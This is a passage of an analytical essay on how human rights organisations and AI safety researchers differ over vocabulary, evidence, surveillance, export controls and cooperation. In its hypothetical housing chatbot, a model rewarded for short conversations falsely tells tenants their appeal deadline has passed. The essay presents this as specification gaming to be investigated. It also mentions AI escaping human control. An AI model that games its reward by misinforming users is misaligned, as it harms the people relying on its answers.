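All three studies are about AI researchers. Applying them to human rights organisations is an inference, though a plausible one, since AI ethics researchers and these organisations share many concerns. But a computer scientist who measures bias in a hiring model works very differently from a lawyer who takes statements from rejected applicants, and may find it much easier than the lawyer would to talk to a safety researcher.

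There appears to be no published survey or interview study of what human rights practitioners or humanities scholars think of AI safety research. The nearest is probably *AI and Civil Society*, for which CIVICUS, a global civil society alliance, received 293 survey responses from its members. Respondents worried about surveillance, disinformation, and platforms that remove legitimate posts or leave up dangerous ones. Many lacked the money and expertise to campaign on AI, and some could not get into forums on AI regulation. CIVICUS's list of questionnaire topics does not include advanced AI or loss of control, so the answers do not show whether members care about either.

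Globethics' *Pathways to inclusion* studied what keeps civil society groups in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and parts of Asia out of AI governance. Its survey had 85 responses. It too is more about access to decisions about AI than about contact with safety researchers.

The list of reviewers in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a more direct sign of distance. It names 30 civil society organisations, including some that work on AI's effects on society, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Access Now are not on the list, though they may have declined or not been asked.

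### Five words that mislead

Some AI safety vocabulary is unfamiliar even to AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 of them, in which only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. A human rights lawyer will know to look up this term, but ordinary words cause more trouble because she already has a meaning for them.

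Human rights lawyers use "safety" to mean that people are secure from violence and abuse, including abuse by the state, while AI safety researchers use it to mean preventing severe harm from capable AI systems. Bristow and colleagues object that reserving the word for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people it affects. If a government founds an AI safety institute to test whether models can help build weapons or escape control, a human rights organisation may expect the institute to examine police software too. When it does not, the organisation may conclude that the government thinks the software is harmless. The word "safety" can also put people off. The Just Security essay on AI safety narratives argues that the debate's shift to existential risk mirrors the technology industry's own story. A reader who agrees might ignore a report with "AI safety"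 in its title, even if it is about AI agents that break into hospitals' computers.

Lawyers and AI safety researchers use "alignment" differently. Lawyers talk of aligning a national law with a treaty, so for them the word implies a legitimate standard. In AI safety, a system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended or, in a broader sense, if it acts on human values. The Dutch risk model may have been quite well aligned in the narrow sense, since it scored people on the factors its developers had chosen, but it still discriminated against foreigners. A lawyer who reads that a model is "aligned" could mistake this for an assurance that it respects rights. The broader sense raises the question of which human values count. Bristow and colleagues note that disadvantaged people may learn to expect less than is good for them, so a system that followed their stated preferences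 could help keep them disadvantaged.

In human rights work, "harm" is something that happens to a person, and it need not be physical or financial. Someone suspected of fraud because of their nationality has been harmed, even if the official later closes the file. Safety researchers also use the word for damage to people, often counted in deaths or dollars, but in tests of language models it can be a label on a piece of text. Bo and colleagues criticise tests that sort a model's outputs into harmful and harmless without studying anyone who uses them. Suppose a company reports that its filter blocks 99 per cent of harmful material. A human rights investigator might welcome this, but the filter could also delete a video of soldiers torturing a prisoner, which she needs as evidence. CIVICUS reports that automated moderation has trouble with such context, including in documentation of human rights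 abuses.

In human rights due diligence, "risk" means risk to people's rights. Amnesty International's *Global* (2023), a statement on generative AI, says developers should identify potential as well as actual harms. AI safety researchers often use the word to mean the risk of a catastrophe. If a laboratory calls a model "low-risk" because it gives little help with biological weapons, a welfare office might take this to mean the model can safely assess benefit claims, although nobody has tested it for that.

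For human rights organisations, "accountability" means that a government or company has to answer for what it did, face consequences and provide a remedy. Ethics researchers use the word in much the same way. Roytburg and Miller match it with the safety term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. The two concepts are connected but very different. A developer might promise accountability and deliver a detailed log of everything its agent does, yet a person wronged by the agent would still have nowhere to complain. A complaints office might never find out what the agent had done without such a log.

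### What counts as evidence

A human rights investigator takes statements from victims and witnesses, checks them against letters, contracts and official records, and asks the accused for a response. Ten well-documented cases can prove that a violation occurred, but they cannot show how common it is, because people who never complained, or never learned that an algorithm had affected them, are missing from the files.

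Safety researchers rely more on evaluations, threat models and forecasts. In an evaluation, they give a model a set of tasks and record how often it does something, such as breaking a rule. Others can repeat the test. A threat model describes the steps by which a system could cause damage, including who would be involved and which safeguards would have to fail. It helps people decide where to put a safeguard, but they need a forecast for the probability of the damage.

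These habits partly reflect which mistakes each side fears. A human rights organisation loses credibility if it accuses a government falsely, so it waits for strong proof. A safety researcher may get strong proof that a model is dangerous only when it is too late, so she is readier to act on a worrying test result. Each can therefore think the other careless, though both are being careful to avoid different mistakes.

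Numerical evaluation results can look more objective than they are. Johnson found that small changes in the wording of a question about the importance of family led Google's LaMDA model to give divergent answers. Safety researchers have found similar problems in their own tools. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a paper warning that instruments meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might instead detect whether the sentence contains a negation.

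Researchers in both fields take the credibility of safety claims seriously. Among the 163 papers that do not ignore the other field, about three quarters of those from each side discuss what makes such a claim credible. This figure is approximate because a language model did the coding and nobody compared it with an independent human reading. AlgorithmWatch also wants evidence to guide the assessment of long-term risks.

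Researchers disagree more about how useful evidence from people is. Bo and colleagues asked researchers how useful different methods would be for studying four risks, ranging from biased decisions to human extinction. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, preferred methods that involve people (such as testing a safeguard with users) over automated ones. For serious present risks, technical researchers' preference for these methods was only a little over half as strong. The preference was also weaker for future risks, which have no victims to interview yet.

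In the interviews, one technical researcher suggested that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher complained that colleagues obsessed with scale do not see how much they could learn from ten people. Cost matters too. One participant said a purely computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. People who doubted the value of such research were probably less likely to volunteer for an interview, so the disagreement may be greater than the interviews suggest.

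### One chatbot failure, investigated twice

Imagine a city's housing office introduces a chatbot to answer tenants' questions. A tenant facing eviction asks it how to appeal. The chatbot tells her the deadline has passed, when she has nine days left. She does not appeal and loses her home.

A human rights investigator would begin with the tenant. She would get the tenant's conversation with the chatbot and the eviction notice, confirm the deadline with a housing lawyer, and look for other tenants who had received the same answer. If she found twelve, she would ask why they believed the chatbot, and might learn that it carried the city's logo and that the office no longer answered its phone. She would also request the contract to find out whether the city had asked for any testing and who had approved the system. Her report would hold the city responsible for denying tenants an effective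 way to challenge their evictions, criticise the supplier's due diligence, and call on the city to reopen the cases.

Her investigation would not cover why the chatbot gave that answer. She could not say whether the answer was a rare accident or a regular fault, or whether the supplier's correction had worked. If the same model also advised patients for a hospital in another city, she would probably never know.

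A safety researcher would begin with the model, asking it the tenant's question 1,000 times in slightly different words and counting the false answers. Suppose there are 30, a rate of 3 per cent. He would then ask the model directly about the deadline. If it stated the rule correctly, the false answers would not be due simply to ignorance. He might discover that the supplier had rewarded the model for ending conversations quickly, and that telling people they had missed the deadline did this. That would be specification gaming. To test the explanation, he would train a copy without the reward and see whether false answers became rarer. He would also want to know whether more capable models developed the same behaviour in a form that was harder to detect.

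His investigation could fully succeed without helping the tenant. He would have no reason to find out who she was, whether the court could still hear her appeal, or whether the city should have used a chatbot for evictions. A humanities scholar might ask why the housing office counted a short conversation as a success, a question neither of the others had set out to answer.

Each investigation would be more useful with the other's results. If 10,000 tenants had asked about appeals, a 3 per cent error rate would mean about 300 false answers, so the investigator's twelve cases would be a small fraction and the city would have to search its records for the rest. She might also have noticed that nine of the twelve tenants had written to the chatbot in Turkish. The safety researcher, who had tested it only in the city's main language, could repeat his test in Turkish. If the error rate in Turkish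 were 9 per cent, the investigator would have strong evidence of discrimination, which her twelve interviews could not have provided.

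## Where measures against catastrophe would restrict rights

Human rights organisations do not need a view on whether AI could destroy humanity to examine what governments do because they fear it might. The two people investigating the housing chatbot did not need one either. A government that takes the danger seriously may require companies to scan their users' conversations, demand identity papers, keep test results secret or stop other countries from buying chips. These measures affect people's rights whether or not the danger is real, and someone has to check whether the government can justify them.

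This argument for engagement should appeal especially to sceptics. If AI cannot cause a catastrophe, people who lose some of their privacy to prevent one get nothing in return. A sceptical organisation still has to read the scenarios, because it can hardly show that a measure is useless without knowing what the measure is supposed to prevent.

The counter-argument is that taking part lends the measures legitimacy. Suppose a ministry asks a human rights group to advise on a scheme for scanning conversations. The group persuades it to delete the results after one year instead of five. The minister then tells parliament that human rights experts helped design the scheme, although the group never got to discuss whether the scanning should happen. Accepting the premise of transformative AI can also concede too much. AlgorithmWatch observes that many people who want unconstrained AI development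 claim the arrival of artificial general intelligence will change every question of political governance. Someone who believes that may regard existing rights as negotiable.

This is a good reason to decline some invitations, but not to ignore the measures. An organisation can publish its own analysis of them or challenge them in court without advising the ministry. Staying away would not stop governments from acting either. The British government held its 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park without most rights groups.

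### When a state may restrict a right

Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no restrictions. Privacy and freedom of expression do allow them, under conditions. OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), which followed revelations about American and British mass surveillance, sets out the test for privacy:

- Legality: a published law must authorise the restriction, and must be precise enough for people to know who may watch them and in what circumstances. Secret rules do not count as law.
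- Legitimate aim: the restriction must serve a purpose such as national security or the protection of other people's lives.
- Necessity: the restriction must have some chance of achieving the aim, and no less intrusive measure would do.
- Proportionality: the benefit must justify the harm to everyone affected, including people who have done nothing wrong.

The state has to show that it meets these conditions. *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, published in Merion West, makes a similar demand of AI safety researchers, arguing that when basic freedoms are at stake, whoever wants to intervene must prove the case for doing so.

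In a grave emergency a state may go further and temporarily suspend some of its obligations under a human rights treaty (derogation). The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), an influential but non-binding text, explain that the danger must threaten the life of the nation. The state must proclaim the emergency, notify the other parties to the treaty and end the measures as soon as it can. It can never suspend the right to life, the ban on torture or freedom of thought, though it can suspend parts of the rights to privacy and expression. Each measure must respond to a present or imminent danger, and a state may not impose a measure "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger".

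A forecast that some model will escape human control within ten years would not meet this standard, but an AI agent that was shutting down a country's electricity grid might. A state can still pass preventive laws years ahead, because an ordinary restriction does not require an imminent danger. Those laws must meet the four conditions, and the state cannot avoid those conditions by calling a forecast an emergency. This answers the objection a safety researcher could raise, that by the time there is an emergency it would be too late to act.

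### Scanning conversations and reporting users

AI companies already scan conversations and report some users to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that software looks for signs of danger, trained staff read what it flags, and the most worrying cases get a closer investigation. The company tells the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The purpose is to prevent ordinary violence, such as school shootings, but a company could use the same system to look for people trying to make biological weapons.

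OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement have risen steeply. The company made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no earlier figure for comparison, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Until recently it typically made about 15 to 30 a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. At the third-quarter rate, it would make at least 800 a year. Anthropic has also reported a user in Florida, and the user now faces a felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026).

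The increase followed a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI's software had flagged the suspect's account eight months earlier, and about a dozen employees had discussed it. Some wanted to inform the police, but the company only banned the account, as Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* recounts. OpenAI now says it would report such an account. It is unclear how much a report would have changed, because local officers had already visited the suspect's home several times over concerns about her mental health.

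Reporting people also does harm. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer who spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI gave information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The authorities accuse him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a great deal. In another case, Mint reports that ChatGPT played along for hours with a Texas teenager's fantasies about shooting his classmates. OpenAI did not report him, and the employees who discussed the case know of no violence by him since.

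An example with invented rates shows why scanning everyone produces so many mistakes. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 1,200 (one in a million) are dangerous. The software detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Two rounds of human review follow, each keeping 90 per cent of the dangerous users flagged and clearing 99 per cent of the harmless ones.

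| Each week | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 1,080 | about 1.2 million | 0.09% |
| Left after the first review | 972 | about 12,000 | 7.5% |
| Left after the second review | 875 | about 120 | 88% |

Because dangerous users are so rare, only one in 1,100 of the people the software flags is dangerous, even though it wrongly flags only one harmless user in a thousand. If a company reported every flag, the police would receive about 1.2 million false reports a week, and no plausible benefit would make that proportionate.

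Human review greatly changes the result, and few flags reach the police in practice. OpenAI makes about 15 referrals a week. But the figures in the table are optimistic, because a realistic crime story that fools the first reviewer may also fool the second. If the second review cleared only half of the remaining harmless users, the company would report 6,000 of them each week along with the 875 dangerous ones. At five minutes per flag, the first review alone would take 2,500 people working full time. The extra checks also let some dangerous users through, and by the end the company has missed 325 of the 1,200.

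Better software would help too. OpenAI's new tool for detecting images of child sexual abuse flagged 48 per cent fewer images in early testing and found the same number of abusive ones, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). The same improvement in the example would still leave more than 600,000 false flags a week, and would probably be harder to achieve, because abuse is visible in an image but a person's intentions are often unclear from what they type.

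Scanning works far better when investigators start with a suspicion. If they scanned only 100,000 people whom they had specific reasons to suspect, and one in a thousand was dangerous, the same software would flag 90 dangerous people and about 100 harmless ones. Police can already ask for a particular user's data. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 in the following six months. But this approach finds only people who have already attracted attention.

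Even a system that never reported the wrong person would raise a question of proportionality, because software would still search more than a billion people's conversations for signs of guilt. OHCHR says that finding "certain needles in a haystack" is not enough to justify a measure, and that a state must weigh the measure's effect on the haystack against the harm it is meant to prevent. It also notes that people who fear surveillance may avoid seeking help with their health. A man troubled by violent thoughts might stop mentioning them to a chatbot, even if it would have urged him to see a doctor.

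A biological weapon could do so much harm that preventing one could justify more intrusion than preventing a school shooting would. A state would still have to show that scanning was likely to find the person making the weapon, and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. Training models to refuse dangerous requests from everyone is less intrusive, because it does not expose users to the police.

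Human rights law places these conditions on states, so they do not directly govern a company's own policy, but they would apply if a law required scanning. OpenAI says its referral criteria are flexible because people planning violence may not mention a target, a method or a time. That flexibility is sensible, but a law that vague would probably fail the legality condition, since users could not tell what would get them reported.

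Canada shows how a law might encourage reporting without openly ordering companies to scan. After Tumbler Ridge, its government considered pressing companies to report more. Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law specialist, called reporting every suspicion "just not workable" (Canadian Press, *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026). Geist's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots* (2026) opposed using an earlier online safety bill for this purpose. Bill C-34, introduced in June, would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly (Lethbridge News Now, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026). According to Cheng, the minister responsible said that the bill would not cover private messaging apps, though people may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend.

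The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that an unclear duty with heavy penalties could lead companies to report harmless people as a precaution. The police might then read conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. Victims' families and the province of British Columbia are also suing OpenAI for failing to report the Tumbler Ridge suspect, and companies that follow these lawsuits will conclude that failing to report someone is a more expensive mistake than reporting a harmless person.

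OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. According to Rijo, the company has not committed to publishing how many referrals it makes by country or how many accounts it bans. To judge whether the scanning is proportionate, a human rights organisation would need to know how many referrals led to charges and how many concerned harmless people.

### Identity checks

Since 2025 OpenAI has required some developers to show a government-issued identity document before they can use its most capable models. For ordinary ChatGPT users, its software estimates from clues such as behaviour whether someone is under 18, and ChatGPT will refuse to give teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, as reported in *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. An adult whom the software mistakes for a minor will also be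 refused that information unless they can prove their age.

Identity checks have a legitimate aim, because they discourage people from misusing a model and help a company keep out anyone it has banned. But they are hardest on people who have good reasons to stay anonymous or who have no papers. A journalist investigating her own government may fear that it will obtain the company's records, and a stateless person may have no valid document to show.

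Proportionality depends mainly on whom the state checks. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that only a company or a government can afford it. Requiring data centres to identify customers who buy that much would therefore affect hardly any private individuals, whereas requiring everyone to show a passport to use a chatbot would affect a billion people, most of whom use it for harmless tasks such as writing emails.

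The difficulty is preventing a narrow rule from being broadened later. New Humanist, a British magazine, recalls that when researchers proposed worldwide monitoring of computing power in 2024, the investor Peter Thiel said it could lead to surveillance of every keystroke. The magazine says this sounds exaggerated, but notes that the researchers themselves warned that such monitoring could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. A law could reduce the danger by setting a high threshold for monitoring, banning any other use of the records, and requiring a parliamentary vote before the threshold is lowered.

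### Secrecy around safety tests

Safety testers have good reason to keep some findings secret, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen would show readers how to do the same. But people have a right to seek and receive information, including information held by public bodies, and a state that withholds such information has to meet the same four conditions.

California's frontier AI law lets large developers remove details from the risk plans they must publish, to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This comes fairly close to the least restrictive option. Trade secrets are the weakest of the three grounds, because protecting them serves the company's profits more than it protects anyone's life.

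Government testers face less demanding rules. According to New Humanist, critics have complained that the British and American AI safety institutes were not created by legislation and that it is unclear why they focus on some risks and not others. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Rights groups are therefore unlikely to learn from the institute's tests whether a model treats people fairly.

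Testers could usually publish what they examined, whether the model failed and what the company did about it, and withhold only the method. An independent reviewer with access to everything could check that they had not withheld anything just to avoid embarrassment. Disclosure matters for the other measures too, because nobody outside the government can judge whether scanning or identity checks are necessary if the evidence of danger is secret.

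### Export controls and open models

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule for advanced AI chips that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, all of them rich, could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Nearly all other countries, including India, Brazil and most of Africa, faced national limits, generally equivalent to about 50,000 leading chips over three years. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before most of it was due to take effect.

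The rule was meant partly to stop dangerous uses of AI and partly to preserve America's lead. A government in Nairobi or Brasília could easily see it as a decision to trust Belgium but not Kenya. It would have had little practical effect on a hospital or a university, because small orders did not count towards the limits. It would have mattered more to a country that wanted to build a large AI industry of its own.

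The test for restricting rights is hard to apply here. The most relevant right, to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, belongs to a separate covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. The United States signed that covenant but never ratified it, and governments disagree about how far their duties extend to people abroad. A human rights organisation would probably lose in court, but it could still raise the test's questions, such as whether a less restrictive measure would work. If the worry is that a buyer will pass chips on to someone dangerous, inspecting data centres might address it with less harm than limiting chip sales to a whole country.

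Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own equipment, and the developer can neither see what they do with it nor take it back. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism raised the threat from such models at a British public inquiry into the 2024 killings in Southport. A careful terrorist can avoid scanning by switching to an open model, so a government that relies on scanning will be tempted to restrict open models too.

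People with little money or little trust in foreign companies would lose most from a general ban on open models. Researchers can adapt an open model to a language that no large company supports, and a human rights group can use one to search victims' statements without sending them to a company in California. Testing the most capable models before release, and holding back only those that give serious help with mass killing, would harm these users much less than a general ban.

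### The vulnerable world and emergency rule

The most far-reaching case for surveillance comes from a 2019 paper by Bostrom. He asks what would happen if someone discovered an easy way to cause mass destruction, such as building a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Most people would never use it, but a few would, and today's limited policing and weak global institutions could not stop all of them. He calls a world "vulnerable" if some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless those conditions changed.

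The Next Web (2019) lists Bostrom's four possible remedies: restricting technological development, changing the range of people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to protect a world vulnerable to catastrophe would require far more preventive policing and global governance. According to Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, he has said the policing might involve everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras, with AI monitoring the recordings. He told Cherwell that the paper "doesn’t exactly argue for mass surveillance" and only observes what protection would require. This is a fair account of a conditional argument, but politicians could still cite the conclusion without the condition.

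*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development does not have to continue. The first objection is weak if the technology is easy to use. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy civilisation, there would be about 800 such people. The second objection is stronger, because governments could restrict one dangerous technology without watching everybody.

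Human rights law gives a further reason to resist the surveillance. Derogations must be temporary, but the surveillance would have to be permanent because the knowledge would never go away. It would also be hard to justify as an ordinary restriction, because it would make privacy the exception, which OHCHR says is not allowed. Even someone who thinks only about survival, and so may give privacy no weight, has a reason to object. The surveillance might replace one existential risk with another, because a government able to watch everyone could also make itself impossible to remove.

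Democracies could adopt emergency powers out of fear of superintelligence long before anyone builds a freedom tag. New Humanist warns of this, and adds that experts may then dismiss judicial review and expiry dates for those powers as luxuries. It gives no example of a government that has done this over AI, so the warning is also about a hypothetical future. Other fears have led to emergency rule, though. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, kept it for almost two years, and wrote several of the powers into ordinary law when it ended.

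The magazine wants rules that parliaments debate in public, courts can review and later governments can reverse, and it criticises companies for lobbying against regulation. Emergency rule is more likely if a government has made no rules before the first disaster, because it will then write them in a panic. This gives human rights organisations a reason to support some regulation early, even if they think a disaster unlikely.

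### Duties that fall on developers

Many of the measures that safety researchers want do not restrict any individual's rights. A law can require a laboratory to test its models, protect them from theft, report serious incidents and admit inspectors without interfering with anyone's conversations. The UN covenant that protects privacy and expression gives rights to individuals, not to companies. Companies have some rights under other instruments, such as the protection of property in Europe, but states regulate dangerous industries without violating those rights. After Tumbler Ridge, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in Canada argued that governments should regulate how companies design chatbots, and that requiring companies to monitor private conversations and report them to the police would not be enough on its own.

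A duty on a company can still restrict its customers' rights, as critics of Bill C-34 fear. A laboratory that is liable for whatever its users do has a strong reason to watch them. Lawmakers can limit this by naming the steps a company must take and stating that general scanning is not required. Incident reports need similar limits. A regulator investigating why a model helped someone plan an attack may need that person's conversation, but it seldom needs other users' names.

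## Proposals for working together and what has come of them

The two communities could sensibly start by working together on duties for developers, such as incident reporting, because both want them and they need not restrict anyone's rights. Scholars have proposed several ways to cooperate on such measures, and a few coalitions have tried to do so since 2025.

### Agreeing on measures but not on reasons

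*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) draws on the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" in constitutional law. Sunstein noticed that judges often agree on how to decide a case while disagreeing about the theory behind the decision. Stix and Maas think such agreements suit AI policy when a practical problem cannot wait and nobody is likely to settle the underlying dispute soon.

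One of their precedents is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No state voted against it in 1948, although eight abstained and its supporters disagreed about where rights come from. A Catholic could justify the ban on torture by God's law and a socialist by human solidarity, and both could accept the same text.

Stix and Maas suggest several subjects for similar agreements on AI, including military uses, disinformation and the publication of research that others could misuse. Another is technology that lets the authorities shape how people think and behave. People who would restrict it because it manipulates citizens today could support the same law as those who fear that a future regime could use it to make its own values permanent.

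They also argue from history that experts have more influence when they are united. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists campaigned together against ballistic missile defences and helped to bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and left a caricature of their field. But the missile scientists also shared a theory of nuclear deterrence, so their success is better evidence that unity helps than that experts can agree without shared reasons.

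Such an agreement can break down when circumstances change. For example, both communities might support a law requiring laboratories to publish their safety tests, the human rights group so that the public is informed and the safety group so that other researchers can check the results. If a test then showed how to make a pathogen more infectious, the safety group would want secrecy, and the two groups would discover that they had never agreed on the purpose of publication. Stix and Maas accept that these agreements are brittle and temporary. They also warn against agreeing only on a vague principle, such as that developers should act responsibly, which would hide the disagreement without producing a policy.

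### Four questions instead of two labels

Some disagreements may be smaller than they look. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that researchers use the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for four things: how advanced an AI system is, and how distant, how certain and how extreme its effects are. The table applies these four distinctions to three cases.

| | Dutch risk model | Attack on Hugging Face | AI that nobody can control |
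|---|---|---|---|
| How advanced is the system? | A simple scoring model | Frontier agents | Far beyond present systems |
| How long do the effects last? | Years, for some families | Mostly short | Perhaps for ever |
| How certain are they? | Documented | Documented | Disputed |
| How extreme are they? | Severe for thousands of families | Limited | Possibly fatal to everyone |

The Dutch model would normally count as a near-term problem, but its effects lasted for years. Prunkl and Whittlestone fear that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" lead researchers to neglect the lasting damage that existing technology can do, for example by changing what people expect of privacy.

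The labels also lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni rejected Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to succeed.

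Asking the questions separately takes almost no effort, but it may only make a real disagreement clearer. The most extreme dangers are usually the least certain, so an organisation still has to decide how much uncertainty it will accept. Separating the questions will not change the mind of someone who believes on principle that the worst-off people alive today come first.

### Working on shared problems

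Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more critical bridging, meaning the search for common ground, which they found in only 59 of the 3,536 papers they scored. Bridging could mean connecting communities, reconciling world views or working on the same problems, and they argue only for the last. They think merging the communities might not be possible and could destroy a useful variety of approaches.

They identify five openings for joint research. The first is to establish what tests of AI systems can and cannot prove. The second is to study how safeguards interfere with one another. For instance, methods that reduce toxic language have made some models biased against marginalised groups. A safety researcher could measure how well such a filter works while a rights researcher finds out whose speech it removes.

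The third opening concerns open models, where one field worries about misuse and the other about who controls AI and who can afford it. The fourth is how many AI systems behave together, because agents built from the same components may fail in the same way at the same time. Only six of the papers that engage with the other field or combine the two fields' ideas deal with this. The last is public oversight and the race between developers. Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety discuss the knowledge and powers that public overseers need, compared with one of the 21 from AI ethics. These numbers are small, but the difference is surprising because holding companies to account is a central concern of AI ethics.

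Outright rejection seems to be rare in these papers. Of the 1,254 times they described or took a position on a particular risk or remedy, they contested it in only 1.4 per cent of cases and accepted it with conditions in more than a quarter. These figures are approximate because a language model did the coding.

The proposal does not address what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge may be the main causes of open hostility between the communities, which are social differences, private funding, lobbying and geopolitical interests. For example, a human rights organisation that objects to a safety group's donors will still object to them even if both groups are interested in open models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that competing political philosophies may contribute to the divide, and that bridging it could sometimes weaken meaningful governance of AI.

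### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) also argues that many smaller harms could together cause an existential catastrophe. Each would leave society a little less able to recover, until a fairly modest shock caused an irreversible collapse. Existential risk researchers have usually imagined a single decisive event instead, and the philosopher Toby Ord makes this part of his definition of an existential catastrophe.

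In her account, something goes wrong in one place, the effects spread through connected systems, those systems amplify them, and eventually the whole system passes a threshold and changes abruptly. For example, a power station may fail and overload neighbouring stations until the grid goes down.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories develop deadly pathogens with the help of AI. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems reinforce one another. More generally, she describes a cycle in which governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

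If she is right, an organisation that fights surveillance or disinformation is already helping to prevent a catastrophe, and can say so without taking a view on superintelligence. Of all the proposals, this one would require the least change to human rights organisations' work.

It also has a serious weakness, because nobody knows where the threshold is. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, but scientists can measure atmospheric carbon dioxide and have no similar measure of a society's resilience. Societies also repair themselves. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal brought down a cabinet and led to compensation for tens of thousands of people, which looks more like a political system correcting itself than a step towards collapse. Kasirzadeh's scenario depends heavily on engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids, which safety researchers already class as potential catastrophes.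 She does not claim that every social harm could contribute to an existential one, so an organisation would still have to show why its own cases could.

### What humanities scholars have proposed

The main initiative from the humanities focuses on how engineers design AI, not on catastrophe. In March 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and the University of Edinburgh held a workshop for more than 70 researchers from over 40 institutions (Gray, 2025, *doing AI differently workshop at Royal Academy of Engineering, 13-14th March 2025*). The institute's white paper, *Doing AI Differently* (2025), which followed in July, argues that the humanities, the arts and qualitative social science should help shape AI systems from the start, not merely supplement engineers' work.

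The paper proposes three technical aims. The first is to build AI systems that can present several valid interpretations instead of a single answer. For example, a system asked what a mourning custom means might explain how two communities understand it differently. The second is to develop alternatives to the few designs that now dominate AI, and the third is to find ways for people and AI to work together that strengthen human abilities.

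The second aim is relevant to safety, although the paper presents it mainly as a matter of culture and inequality. If nearly every AI product relies on the same few designs, one flaw can appear in all of them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two fields to study similar shared failures together.

Public money followed in February 2026, when British and Canadian research councils brought researchers to Montreal to form teams. According to *Shaping AI design through the humanities*, from Britain's national research funder, UKRI, applicants were to come without a team or a finished idea, and those who attended could then apply for up to five grants from a total of £780,000 for British teams and C$1 million for Canadian ones. Together, these sums are well under 1 per cent of what AI safety funders gave in 2025. The projects had to start before October 2026 and can run until April 2028, so it is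 too early to judge them.

The white paper criticises the way narrow metrics shape AI, but each grant-funded project must produce a working prototype that measurably improves how well an AI system interprets things. A historian may doubt that anyone can score an interpretation. UKRI also admits that AI with a better grasp of culture could be used for targeted manipulation, which is one of the dangers that safety researchers study. However, its programme description does not mention loss of control or specifically invite people who work on that problem.

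Other funders bring AI and the humanities together for a different purpose. Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and AI Virtual Institute Development Awards* (2026) support 11 teams that use AI to advance research in fields ranging from archaeology to dance. Their main aim is not to give scholars more influence over how companies build AI.

### Human rights in company safety policies

Leading AI laboratories explain in their published frontier safety policies which dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if they find them. Companies could add human rights due diligence to these policies. In September 2026, Türk instead asked companies to include safety standards in their human rights due diligence, which could have much the same result.

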